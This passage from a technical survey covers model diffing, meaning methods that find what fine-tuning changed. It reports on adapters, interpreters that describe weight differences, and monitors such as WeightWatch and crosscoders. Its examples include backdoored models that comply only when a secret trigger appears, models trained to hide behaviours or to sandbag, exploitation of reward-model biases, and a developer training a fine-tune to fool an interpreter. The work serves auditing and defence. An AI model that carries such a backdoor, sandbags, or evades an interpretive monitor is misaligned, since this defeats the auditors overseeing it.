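Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) later developed a method that allows this kind of test. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* starts with an existing full fine-tune instead of training a small one, which avoids the risk that a small adapter learns the ability differently from a full fine-tune. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained on reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek R1.

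A transcoder adapter is a small network that runs beside the base model's MLP and learns to supply what fine-tuning changed:

fine-tuned MLP(x) ≈ base MLP(x) + T(x).

T(x) is a constant vector plus a sum of terms of the form

max(0, e·x + c) d.

Each term, or feature, resembles a rank-one adapter with input vector e and output vector d, except that it contributes nothing until e·x exceeds a threshold. The adapter has 8,192 features in each of the 28 layers, about 229,000 in all. A penalty during training keeps most of them at zero. In the version Hu and colleagues studied most closely, an average of 1.4 features per layer were active at each token.

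They fitted the features on 50,000 reasoning transcripts so that the combined model would match the fine-tuned model's activations and predictions. Everything outside the MLPs came from the fine-tuned model. With only the base MLPs, the combined model gave short answers and showed little sign of reasoning, so the changes outside the MLPs were not enough to produce reasoning. Adding the transcoder adapters made its answers as long as the fine-tuned model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

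A language model classified only 8.6% of a sample of features as related to reasoning, 37% as related to technical subjects, and about 48% as related to general language. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may mostly add knowledge of these subjects. The count supports this only weakly, as they partly acknowledge, because a feature that changes one rare symbol counts as much as one that doubles the length of an answer.

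The study of hesitation measured effects instead. In one example, the model had correctly solved a competition problem, getting 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced the contributions to this prediction and found some features that directly promoted words of hesitation, and others that were active on the prompt's fixed formatting tokens and fed into the first kind. The answer 70 made no meaningful contribution, and no feature appeared to check it or express doubt, so at least in this case "Wait" did not seem to result from detecting a possible mistake.

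They then searched the whole adapter for such features and found 4,812 with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promoted most, and 811 that were active mainly at one fixed position in the prompt format. Together these make up 2.4% of the features.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full transcoder adapter | 5.5 |
| Hesitation-word features removed | 1.5 |
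| Both kinds removed | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with only prompt-format features added | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with only hesitation-word features added | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both kinds added | 8.2 |

Removing features chosen for promoting "wait" predictably makes the word rarer. Adding features is more informative, because neither kind did much alone but the two together produced more hesitation than the full adapter. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

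Removing the two kinds of feature made answers less than half as long. Accuracy did not change on three tests and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, a difference of about two problems. Much of the hesitation was therefore unnecessary for correct answers. Suppressing the same features in the actual fine-tuned model also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the features cause hesitation, though only for one small model that learned to reason from another model's transcripts. The transcoder adapters also do not explain changes in attention.

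### How small an update can be

Reinforcement learning can work with even smaller updates than the 448 adapters. When Thinking Machines used RL to train Llama 3.1 8B on school and competition mathematics, rank-one adapters matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within experimental noise.

They had expected this because RL supplies little information. Their algorithm learns from one reward per attempt, so a right-or-wrong reward provides at most about one bit. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, training supplies at most 320,000 bits. Rank-one adapters for this model have 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold them. In SFT, every token of the example responses carries information, so a long response can supply thousands of bits.

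Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It takes the strongest r terms of a base matrix's own SVD, UΣVᵀ, and changes the matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

The P's are fixed random r × r matrices, with r = 2 in the main experiments. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which several weight matrices can share. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RL on mathematics, including an average over six tests.

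| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME'24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters recovered two thirds of the average gain from full RL, and training 196 recovered 87%. In a separate experiment on GSM8K alone, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with RL but only to 83% with SFT. The untrained model's score differs by 12 points between the two experiments, so much of the 15-point gain in the second may come from adapting to that experiment's prompt and answer format.

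TinyLoRA's thirteen parameters control a rank-two change in each of the model's 196 matrices. The random P matrices determine how each parameter affects these changes, so there are not simply thirteen directions to interpret. TinyLoRA is therefore better for measuring how much information training has to specify than for interpreting what the model learned. It also shows that RL can succeed along the strongest directions of the base matrices, which Zhu and colleagues believe RL avoids.

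Other experiments suggest that an update can be too small. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from transcripts. Its average score was 40.5% before training and 44.9% after full RL. Rank-32 adapters reached 42.5%, but rank-one adapters stayed at 40.5%. The model's earlier training may already have produced the gains that a very small update can provide. The learning rate may also have been wrong for rank one, since Yin and colleagues used shared settings, while Thinking Machines searched for the best rate at each rank.

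The choice of which parameters to train can matter more than how many are trained. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) froze A and trained only 10,000 entries of B across all the adapters of Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the entries were chosen at random, RL barely changed accuracy on GSM8K, from 9.5% to 9.8%. Training the entries with the largest average gradients instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, slightly above ordinary LoRA. Under SFT, random entries did nearly as well as selected ones on most tests, probably because SFT gradients point in similar directions from step to step, while RL gradients mostly cancel out except in a few entries.

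Larger adapters can fail too. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen3-8B with rank-64 adapters worked at a batch size of 64 but collapsed at batch sizes of 128 and 256, while rank-256 adapters failed at all three. The failed adapters had concentrated their energy in relatively few directions, so a concentrated update can indicate failed training as well as a simple solution.

### Whether the ability was already there

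Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems and that training changes only its style, for example by making it write longer answers. The size of the update supports the first claim. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, far too few to describe how to do school mathematics, so the knowledge must come almost entirely from the frozen weights. Training can only select among the behaviours that changing those 13 numbers can produce.

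That doesn't mean the base model could already do the task. Correcting one wrong sign can make a useless program work without changing the rest of the code. Similarly, a small update might connect abilities that the base model never uses together.

One way to distinguish these cases is to give the base model a better prompt or more attempts. Sinii and colleagues found that adding a single word to the prompt reproduced most of the gain from their last-layer steering vector, so that part of the gain needed no new ability. Results from repeated attempts are less consistent. With 32 attempts per problem, Yin and colleagues' base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME'24 problems (76.7%) at least once, compared with 17 (56.7%) after full RL. On HMMT, another 30-problem competition, the number solved rose from 7 (23.3%) to 12 (40.0%) after RL.

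The argument from size is much weaker for the 448 rank-one adapters. Their training data contain roughly 10 million tokens, or about 10 million bits at one bit per token. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that a network can store up to two bits per parameter, so the adapters' 8.4 million parameters could hold about 17 million bits. The adapters are tiny compared with the model, but in principle they are large enough to memorise all their training data. The scores alone therefore can't show that the adapters only brought out an ability the model already had.

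The differences in required size between models are more informative. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance. This would be expected if pretraining had given some models more of the ability than others. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, or even the test problems, in which case a small update might partly be recovering memorised answers.

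*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* proposes using the full curve of performance against the number of trained parameters to distinguish eliciting an existing ability from teaching a new one. In its experiments, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, while recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands. A useful control for the reasoning adapters would be a task the base model cannot already know, such as recalling invented facts. If the adapters learned those facts as easily as they learned to reason, their small size would be weak evidence of what the base model already knew.

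## Training a model to describe its own weight difference

With the methods described so far, an analyst has to put directions into words, using token lists, texts that score at the extremes of a direction, or the effects of an edit. Researchers can instead train a language model to answer questions about a weight difference directly. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls this task WeightDiffQA. The input is a base model, a fine-tuned version and a question about how they differ, and the output is an answer in words. Researchers can choose a change and then fine-tune a model to have it, so they know the correct answer in advance, which is rare in interpretability.

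Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) uses thousands of fine-tunes of the same base model to train a single LoRA adapter, the interpreter. Adding the interpreter to a new fine-tune of that base lets the fine-tuned model describe what changed in it.

### Training the interpreter

Each training example starts with a question q and its answer y, for instance "What topic have you been trained on?" and "Harry Potter". A language model with a system prompt that makes it a Harry Potter fan writes a set of chat responses, and the researchers fine-tune the base model M on them. The result is a model Mᵢ with a known label yᵢ. They repeat this for thousands of labels, freeze all the fine-tunes, and train one adapter A on top of them to minimise

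−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | qᵢ; Mᵢ + A).

This is the ordinary SFT loss, except that the model under the adapter changes with each example. The question is always the same, so apart from guessing common topics, the adapter can lower the loss only by making the answer depend on ΔW.

For each weight matrix, the combined model uses

W + ΔW + BA,

where BA is the interpreter's product. The order of addition doesn't matter. One can therefore think of the combined model as the fine-tuned model plus the interpreter's adapter, or as a fixed interpreter, W + BA, to which one adds the difference to be described. On the second view, M, A and q never change, so the answer is a function of ΔW alone (if the model always picks the most likely token).

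The drawback is that the model describing ΔW also contains it. Goel and colleagues warn that the two adapters could interfere with each other, and that the interpreter has no access to the original model for comparison. A developer with a copy of the interpreter could also train a fine-tuned model to give an innocent answer when the interpreter is attached.

### Hidden topics and news headlines

In the first experiment, Goel and colleagues trained 4,760 rank-one adapters, each of which makes the model bring up a particular topic when the prompt contains a secret code. One adapter makes the model compare language models to basketball stars if the message starts with "Your SEP code is 432", and answer normally otherwise. They trained a rank-16 interpreter on 4,660 of these adapters and tested it on the other 100.

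The second experiment used 8,860 rank-eight adapters, again with 100 held out. Each adapter was trained on 100 invented news stories about one event. The interpreter had to produce the headline the stories were based on, which never appeared in them. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true headline.

| Interpreter | Topic, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Topic, Gemma3-4B | Headline, Gemma3-4B |
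|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None (same question) | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Ordinary conversation reveals little about the hidden topics. When a second model guessed the topic from the fine-tuned model's answers to 20 chat questions, it scored 1.38 for Qwen3-4B. It did about as well as DIT only when each question started with the secret code that triggers the topic.

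The result on news headlines is less impressive because the story isn't hidden, so one can ask the fine-tuned model for a news story and have another model summarise it. DIT did better than this baseline, partly because the baseline's summaries included details that weren't in the headline, and partly because DIT's interpreter was trained on 8,760 headlines in the expected style.

### What carries over and what doesn't

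The topic interpreter also worked with triggers absent from its training data. It scored 4.66 when the trigger was a zero-width space (an invisible character) at the start of the message, and 4.58 when the character was at a random position. The second test was somewhat easier, because the 20-question baseline rose to 2.31, which suggests that those fine-tunes often revealed their topic without the trigger. Although the interpreter was trained only on rank-one differences, it also described adapters of up to rank 64 well. It did well on fully fine-tuned Gemma3-4B models and noticeably worse on fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B models.

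As the table shows, an interpreter trained on one kind of change was almost useless on the other. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training set.

DIT also failed to find the triggers. Interpreters trained to name the three-digit code instead of the topic were wrong on all 100 test fine-tunes for each of five models. Guessing would give 0.5 correct answers in 500, so the interpreters did no better than chance. The paper suggests that naming a trigger may be inherently harder than describing the behavior it unlocks, just as it is harder to find a password that a program accepts than to see what the program does once it is unlocked. But there are only 1,000 codes, so in this case one could try them all. The paper also proposes combining an interpreter with a search.

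A 2025 forum post by Goel and colleagues about the method describes another failed attempt. They trained a soft prompt, a set of vectors placed in the base model's input, to make the base model imitate a fine-tune. The base model then closely reproduced the fine-tune's behaviour, but the soft prompt resembled neither the trigger nor the change.

### Introspection adapters

A larger version of the method generalises much better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter for Llama 3.3 70B on about 600 fine-tunes in six categories, including backdoors, rare quirks and harmful roles. After SFT, they added a DPO stage to train it to prefer accurate reports over invented ones.

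AuditBench contains 56 models that have learned to conceal a behaviour. An investigating agent identified the behaviour in 59% of runs with the interpreter, versus 53% with the next-best tool. The agent could also chat with the model and make ten guesses, so the 59% does not measure the accuracy of a single description. The interpreter named the right behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

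The interpreter also gave useful but incomplete answers about other unfamiliar fine-tunes. For nine models trained to obey harmful requests written in cipher, a summary of its reports identified the missing refusals in 57.8% of runs, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. A model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models described 16 of them with the interpreter and two without it. The descriptions never included the aim that connected the biases, which was to get high reward scores.

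The training set affects what the interpreter tends to report. In one comparison, adding a category of harmless roles cut the rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Only one of the eight interpreters compared was trained without this category, so some of the gap may be due to chance. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the harmless examples make the interpreter less likely to report harm. If so, part of its success on AuditBench, where all the hidden behaviours are concerning, comes from a general tendency to report harm and not from information in the weights.

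### Is this weight comparison?

The interpreter gets information about the change from ΔW by running the fine-tuned model. If a term in ΔW has an input direction v that responds only to a secret code, the term adds nothing when the question doesn't contain that code. The interpreter can still activate the term by shifting the layer's input along v, and later layers can turn the resulting output into the name of a topic. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers describes a similar intuition, that the interpreter brings up the concept and then puts it in the right format.

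Shenoy and colleagues found evidence for this in Qwen3-14B, where a rank-one interpreter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 interpreter on all layers. Even a fixed vector added at one layer raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times that of the unmodified models. A fixed vector can't contain a procedure for decoding weight matrices, so it must be making the model output information that its activations already represent.

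Another of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea that the interpreter describes differences. They used an AuditBench model as the base, trained an interpreter on new fine-tunes of it, and then applied the interpreter to the unmodified base. ΔW was zero, so there was no difference to describe. The interpreter still reported the AuditBench behaviour in 8% of answers for one model and 10% for another, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was part of ΔW. It therefore reports behaviours the model already had as well as those added by ΔW, though it reports the added ones more often.

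DIT is therefore closer to questioning the fine-tuned model than to comparing weights. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their interpreter works mainly on weights or on activations.

### Models that take weights as input

Some 2026 methods give the weights to a separate model and never run the fine-tuned model, so it can't influence the answer through its own computation. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) applies QR and then SVD to each adapter to remove the ambiguity of the factors B and A, then uses a classifier to predict the adapter's attributes and performance from the result.

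*LoRAcles* (2026) introduces language models that answer open questions about adapter weights. To obtain training data easily, the researchers train adapters on small sets of ordinary documents and ask the interpreter about those documents. One answer in the published training data, for example, describes practical advice on managing asthma. Performance improved smoothly as the number of training adapters increased to 100,000. The researchers claim the best results on AuditBench and the first non-trivial success at naming backdoor triggers that depend on meaning, a task related to the one DIT failed. They also report some success with full fine-tunes, but acknowledge that the interpreters hallucinate and describe only the most prominent changes.

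According to a LoRAcles model card for Qwen3-Coder-30B, the method compresses the weight difference into "direction tokens" and adds them to the interpreter's residual stream. The interpreter can easily learn to ignore these tokens, as happened with the first Qwen3-14B version. According to that model's card, it scored 0% on AuditBench because the tokens' magnitudes varied 32-fold between adapters of different rank. With the rsLoRA scale, its score peaked at 48.2%.

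Under that score, a model counts as solved if any of six answers is right. Shenoy and colleagues' interpreters for Qwen3-14B were right in about 10% of single answers on AuditBench. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being right, at least one of six would be right 47% of the time, so the two results may not differ much. According to the same card, loosely worded answer keys inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

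In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) give the most careful comparison of reading weights with running them. They try to recover skill documents, which are long instructions that developers compile into adapters to save space in the prompt. For 37 unseen skills in Qwen3-8B, the table gives the share of key instructions recovered, the same share with another skill's adapter attached, and the share of the recovered text that the original document doesn't support.

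| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter | Unsupported text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned encoding of the weights | 22.7% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Keywords and similar lines found from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% | 54% |
| Most similar training document | 26.9% | – | 66% |
| Running the adapter | 38.7% | 1.5% | 39% |
| Running the adapter, plus keywords and lines | 43.7% | 1.3% | 39% |

The learned encoding seems to match the keyword method only because its writer also receives the keywords and lines. Replacing the encoded adapter makes no difference. Swadha and colleagues also measured how much more probable the true document becomes with the right adapter than with a wrong one. The learned encoding provided about one bit per 1,000 tokens, compared with over 5,000 from running the adapter. Just identifying one of the 11,000 training skills takes 13.4 bits.

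The weights do contain the missing information. A separate network, trained to match adapters to documents, picked the right document from 237 candidates for each of the 37 skills. The difficulty is turning the weights into text, and the LoRAcles results suggest that training on far more adapters may help.

Running the adapter worked this well only because training had stored the document's text in it. Swadha and colleagues also trained adapters only on answers shaped by the document, which is closer to an ordinary fine-tune. These adapters carried the skill, providing 47% to 58% of the benefit of having the document in the prompt. But the same writers recovered only 1% to 2% of the instructions from them, and a writer trained on 45 adapters of this kind recovered about 7%. DIT had thousands of training examples and had to produce only a topic or a headline, so its high scores don't show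 that a long description would be equally accurate.

### Detecting a fluent but false description

None of these methods guarantees a true answer. An interpreter trained only on fine-tunes with a topic will name a topic for any model, because its training included no examples where the right answer is "nothing". The simplest control is to run the interpreter on the unchanged base model and on harmless fine-tunes, and count how often it reports something. Shenoy and colleagues' interpreter fails this test fairly often, and many of its reports about the base model describe behaviours from its training set.

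The more often an interpreter makes false reports, the weaker the evidence each report provides. In another test, their interpreter reported sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) in 33.0% of its answers about two models that sandbag and in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't. If an auditor initially thought a model had a 10% chance of sandbagging, one report of sandbagging should raise that estimate to only about 19%.

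A second control is to swap weight differences between fine-tunes, as in the wrong-adapter column above. If the description of one fine-tune fits the others equally well, the interpreter is producing plausible text without using the weights. The test fine-tunes should also include kinds of change that are absent from the training set. With seven categories of training data, Shenoy and colleagues' interpreters for Qwen3-14B correctly described 64.4% of new behaviours of familiar kinds, but their success rate on AuditBench stayed near 10%.

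The best evidence for or against a particular description is the model's behaviour. To check a description of a model as giving bad advice about car repairs, for example, one can ask the base model and the fine-tune the same questions about cars and compare their answers. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the behaviour may need a trigger that the description leaves out. Another test is to give the description to the base model as an instruction and see whether it then acts like the fine-tune. Swadha and colleagues tried this in a text game about household tasks. Descriptions written by an agent that had run both models raised the share of moves on which the base model and the fine-tune agreed from 58.1% to 64.6%, so they explained about 16% of the disagreement.

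A description can pass this test without coming from the fine-tune. In the same game, the base model won 25.4% of the time alone and 58.1% with the agent's instructions. With instructions from an agent that had studied an unrelated adapter, it won 52.1%, which is within the margin of error of the 58.1% result. The unrelated adapter worked nearly as well because a capable agent can work out how to play on its own. Arbitrary changes make a better test because nobody can guess them. When Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to add a pointless step, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move, agents that ran the adapters stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and the wrong one in none. Agents that saw only the base model or expert games never stated either rule.

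## What weight comparison misses and what activation comparison misses

An analyst who wants to describe a fine-tune can start from its weights or from its activations, and the two can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Suppose the weight difference of one layer has only two directions:

ΔW = 3u₁v₁ᵀ + 0.3u₂v₂ᵀ.

Suppose also that v₁·x is typically 0.01 and v₂·x is typically 5 on ordinary text. A rare trigger phrase raises v₁·x to 5.

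| Direction | Strength | Input, ordinary text | Output change, ordinary text | Input, trigger | Output change, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 5 | 15 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 |

The SVD ranks the strong direction first, with 99% of the energy, so the weak one looks like noise. On ordinary text, however, the weak direction changes the output 50 times as much as the strong one, so an analyst who records activations there will find the weak direction and overlook the strong one. When the trigger appears, the strong direction changes the output ten times as much as the weak one. Both rankings are correct, but the SVD of ΔW measures how much the weight change could affect any input vector of a given length, while activations depend on the inputs tested.

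### Weighting the difference by its inputs

The two rankings are related by a short calculation. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over all the tokens in a collection of text, where x is the layer's input. The average squared length of the change that the layer writes is then

average of ‖ΔWx‖² = trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = ‖ΔW C^½‖²,

where C^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. The SVD of ΔW C^½ therefore ranks directions by how much they change the layer's output on that text. If its terms are sᵢpᵢqᵢᵀ, the average of (pᵢ·ΔWx)² is exactly sᵢ². The same output directions would come from running the text through the layer, recording every ΔWx, and finding the directions with the largest mean square.

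If the two inputs in the example are uncorrelated, the weighted strengths are 1.5 for the weak direction and 0.03 for the strong one. The plain SVD is the special case where C is the identity matrix, meaning that every input direction is equally common.

The input vector that determines the output change along pᵢ is ΔWᵀpᵢ, since pᵢ·ΔWx = (ΔWᵀpᵢ)·x. The vectors qᵢ can't be labeled as input directions, because the weighting has stretched them.

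Researchers already use this decomposition for other purposes. *CARE* (2026), a method for compressing attention matrices, proves the same identity for the difference between a matrix and its low-rank replacement. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) uses it to choose a subspace to train in. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for detecting AI-generated images, uses it to choose which parts of a matrix to preserve and which to fine-tune. All three decompose the original weights rather than a fine-tuning difference, so they don't show how interpretable the weighted directions of ΔW would be.

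The main benefit is that the ranking reflects outputs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* predicts that this will improve accuracy over the plain SVD, especially in layers with outlier features. It also lets an analyst who keeps only the first k terms see what share of the change in the layer's output on that text those terms reproduce. Energy in the plain ΔW doesn't measure this, which may be one reason truncated models sometimes keep most of the energy but lose the behaviour.

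The method's drawback is that it needs text. A running update keeps the memory for C constant regardless of the amount of text, but C can still be large. The down-projection in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 inputs, so its C has about 206 million entries.

Weighting by ordinary text also hides triggers. If the trigger affects a share p of tokens, it adds about 25p to the mean square of v₁·x, and the strong direction's weighted strength becomes roughly 15√p. It reaches the weak direction's 1.5 only when p is 1%. At one token in a million, the weighted strength rises from 0.030 to 0.034, too small a change to notice.

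*COMPASS* subtracts the average input before computing C. An analyst studying a weight difference should skip this step, because it would discard the constant part ΔWx̄, which makes some small adapters nearly equivalent to steering vectors. Massive activations distort C even more than they distort an average output, because C squares them. It is safer to leave out the tokens with massive activations and examine them separately.

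For each singular direction of ΔW, an analyst with both models and some ordinary text can compute the singular value σᵢ and the typical size of vᵢ·x, which shows how strongly the text activates that direction. A direction with a large σᵢ but a small typical vᵢ·x is a candidate for a trigger. Gradient descent builds input directions out of training inputs, so a strong direction that ordinary text hardly activates suggests that the fine-tuning text was unlike ordinary text. Such a direction is only a candidate, because a harmless fine-tune on Latin poetry would produce the same pattern.

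### Five poisoned models

Zhong and Raghunathan made the most direct comparison of the two approaches so far. They tested WeightWatch, their monitor based on the output directions of ΔW, on the five PPO models from the competition on poisoned human ratings. These models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger.

The activation baseline runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and measures the length of the difference between their middle-layer activations just before the answer begins. Zhong and Raghunathan measured this length on 5,000 ordinary prompts and flagged any new prompt whose length was above the 98th percentile of those lengths. The table shows how many prompts each method flagged.

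| Model | Weight directions, trigger present | Activation difference, trigger present | Activation difference, harmful request without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In models 3, 4 and 5, the baseline flagged harmful requests more often when the trigger was missing. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the same training having taught the models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger. Both lessons change the activations, and projecting onto separate directions can distinguish them in a way that measuring the length of the change cannot.

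However, the comparison favours WeightWatch, which checks more than a thousand directions at every token and used about 45,000 conversations to set its ranges. The baseline uses one number per prompt, the length of the activation difference at one layer and one token. Zhong and Raghunathan chose that layer and token because late layers worked less well and massive activations distorted the measure at other tokens. But a fairer baseline would also keep a range for each of many directions, such as the main directions of the activation difference on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the study had no other baseline based on activation differences, and that the research on averaged activation differences does not cite the weight-based work.

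A second experiment shows why rare behaviours are hard to find from activations alone. For model 5, Zhong and Raghunathan joined the residual stream after every layer into one vector per prompt and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The set contained the 313 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. The first two components separated triggered prompts from the rest when they added 313 harmful requests with the trigger, but not when they added only ten.

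This follows from how PCA works. If the averages of two groups are a distance d apart, and a share p of the prompts belongs to one group, the difference adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. With 313 triggered prompts out of 939, that is 0.22d². With ten out of 636, it is 0.015d², about a fourteenth as much, and other differences between the prompts contribute more variance. In real traffic with one triggered prompt in 10,000, it would be 0.0001d².

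Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of methods for detecting concepts in activations. When the share of positive examples fell from half to 1%, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.695 to 0.038 for PCA and from 0.702 to 0.239 for sparse autoencoders. These drops are weaker evidence than they look, because F1 falls as positives become rarer even if the detector stays the same. For example, a detector that catches 70% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data and 0.045 when 1% of examples are positive.

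Outputs were misleading too. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the probabilities of the answer's first word across kinds of prompt. Harmful requests with the trigger resembled harmless ones, because answers to both often began with "Sure", while answers to harmful requests without the trigger usually began with "Sorry". A search for unusual first words would have flagged the refusals and missed the backdoor.

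WeightWatch chooses its directions without triggered examples, but it still needs activations to flag anything, and its open-ended audit needs texts that bring out the behaviour.

### Unrelated text that reveals the training topic

Activations can also reveal what a model was fine-tuned on when the text it processes is unrelated. The best evidence is in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the October 2025 study of average activation differences on the first few tokens of ordinary text. The study covers 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six gave hints about a secret word in a game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

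Minder and colleagues used a technique called Patchscope to turn each average into words. It inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, then records which words the model assigns high probability. Depending on the model and the kind of organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments". For the cat model, the most likely token, at 95%, was an arrow from the prompt's own format, but "cat" ranked fifth and "kitty" tenth.

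They then gave GPT-5 these tokens, along with 20 answers steered by the average difference, and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tune. Another model graded its description from 1 to 5. A control agent received only unsteered answers to the same 20 questions. Agents could also send a limited number of further prompts to the base and fine-tuned models.

| Information | Further prompts | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
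|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires only the general subject, such as cake baking, while higher grades require details, such as the false claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. The method therefore finds the topic in 91% of cases, but most of the details in less than a third.

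Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always shifting its activations towards baking. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average activation difference between them with the base model's component. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose, so the shift helps with those documents. The loss on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift does harm there. In Gemma, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but no more than it did with control directions, which were the differences between activations at two random tokens.

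This constant shift corresponds to the weak direction in the opening example, whose input is present in nearly all text. The study shows that if a change is always active, it can be easy to identify even on unrelated text. The study did not decompose any weights, so it doesn't show whether an SVD would have missed these topics.

This may hold only for narrow training. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents reduced the traces considerably, and at a one-to-one ratio no agent reached an average grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the one-to-ten ratio removed the trace completely, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts, so part of the effect came from the model learning less. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, and models adapted to a somewhat broader domain fell between the chat models and the narrowly trained ones. Minder and colleagues conclude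 that narrowly trained model organisms are poor substitutes for realistic fine-tunes, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the trained behaviour.

The method also averages over texts, which shrinks the contribution of any rare effect. If one text in 10,000 contained the trigger from the opening example, the strong direction's 15 units would add only 0.0015 to the average.

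### What a learned dictionary adds

One average vector also merges all the changes that are active together. A crosscoder can separate them. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, in which each feature has one strength per token but two output vectors, one for reconstructing each model's activation. If d_base and d_ft are those two vectors, the ratio

‖d_ft‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

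is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for one that only the fine-tuned model uses.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary crosscoders do badly on narrow fine-tunes. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct whole activations with a limited number of active features, so it uses those features for what the two models share. If fine-tuning changes an activation by 1% of its length, ignoring the change produces a squared error of only 0.01% of the activation's squared length.

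Their version adds a loss for the difference itself:

‖(b − a) − (D_ft − D_base)z‖²,

where a and b are the base and fine-tuned activations, the columns of D_ft and D_base are the output vectors, and z contains only features reserved for differences, which make up 80% of the dictionary. They also collect text on which the models differ. The base model answers 100,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then read all the answers. If the fine-tuned model misbehaves in some of its answers, the behaviour enters the data without anyone having to guess what it is. A behaviour that needs a secret trigger would still be missing.

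The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms of the same four kinds as in the previous study. For each organism, they took the three features with the highest ratio, added or subtracted each feature's vector while the model ran, and read the texts that activated the feature most. They counted an organism as solved if at least one feature made sense and changed the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder solved all ten, while the best earlier crosscoder solved six. The paper reports that two simpler ones solved four each, but its list of successes shows five for one of them.

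The main benefit is that different features separate different behaviors. In the misaligned models, one feature increased or reduced harmful answers, and another controlled refusals. Adding the refusal feature made the models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with jailbreaks. In the word-game model, one feature produced caution and another produced riddles. Adding the misalignment feature to models trained on bad medical advice often produced risky financial suggestions, so the feature did not closely match the training subject.

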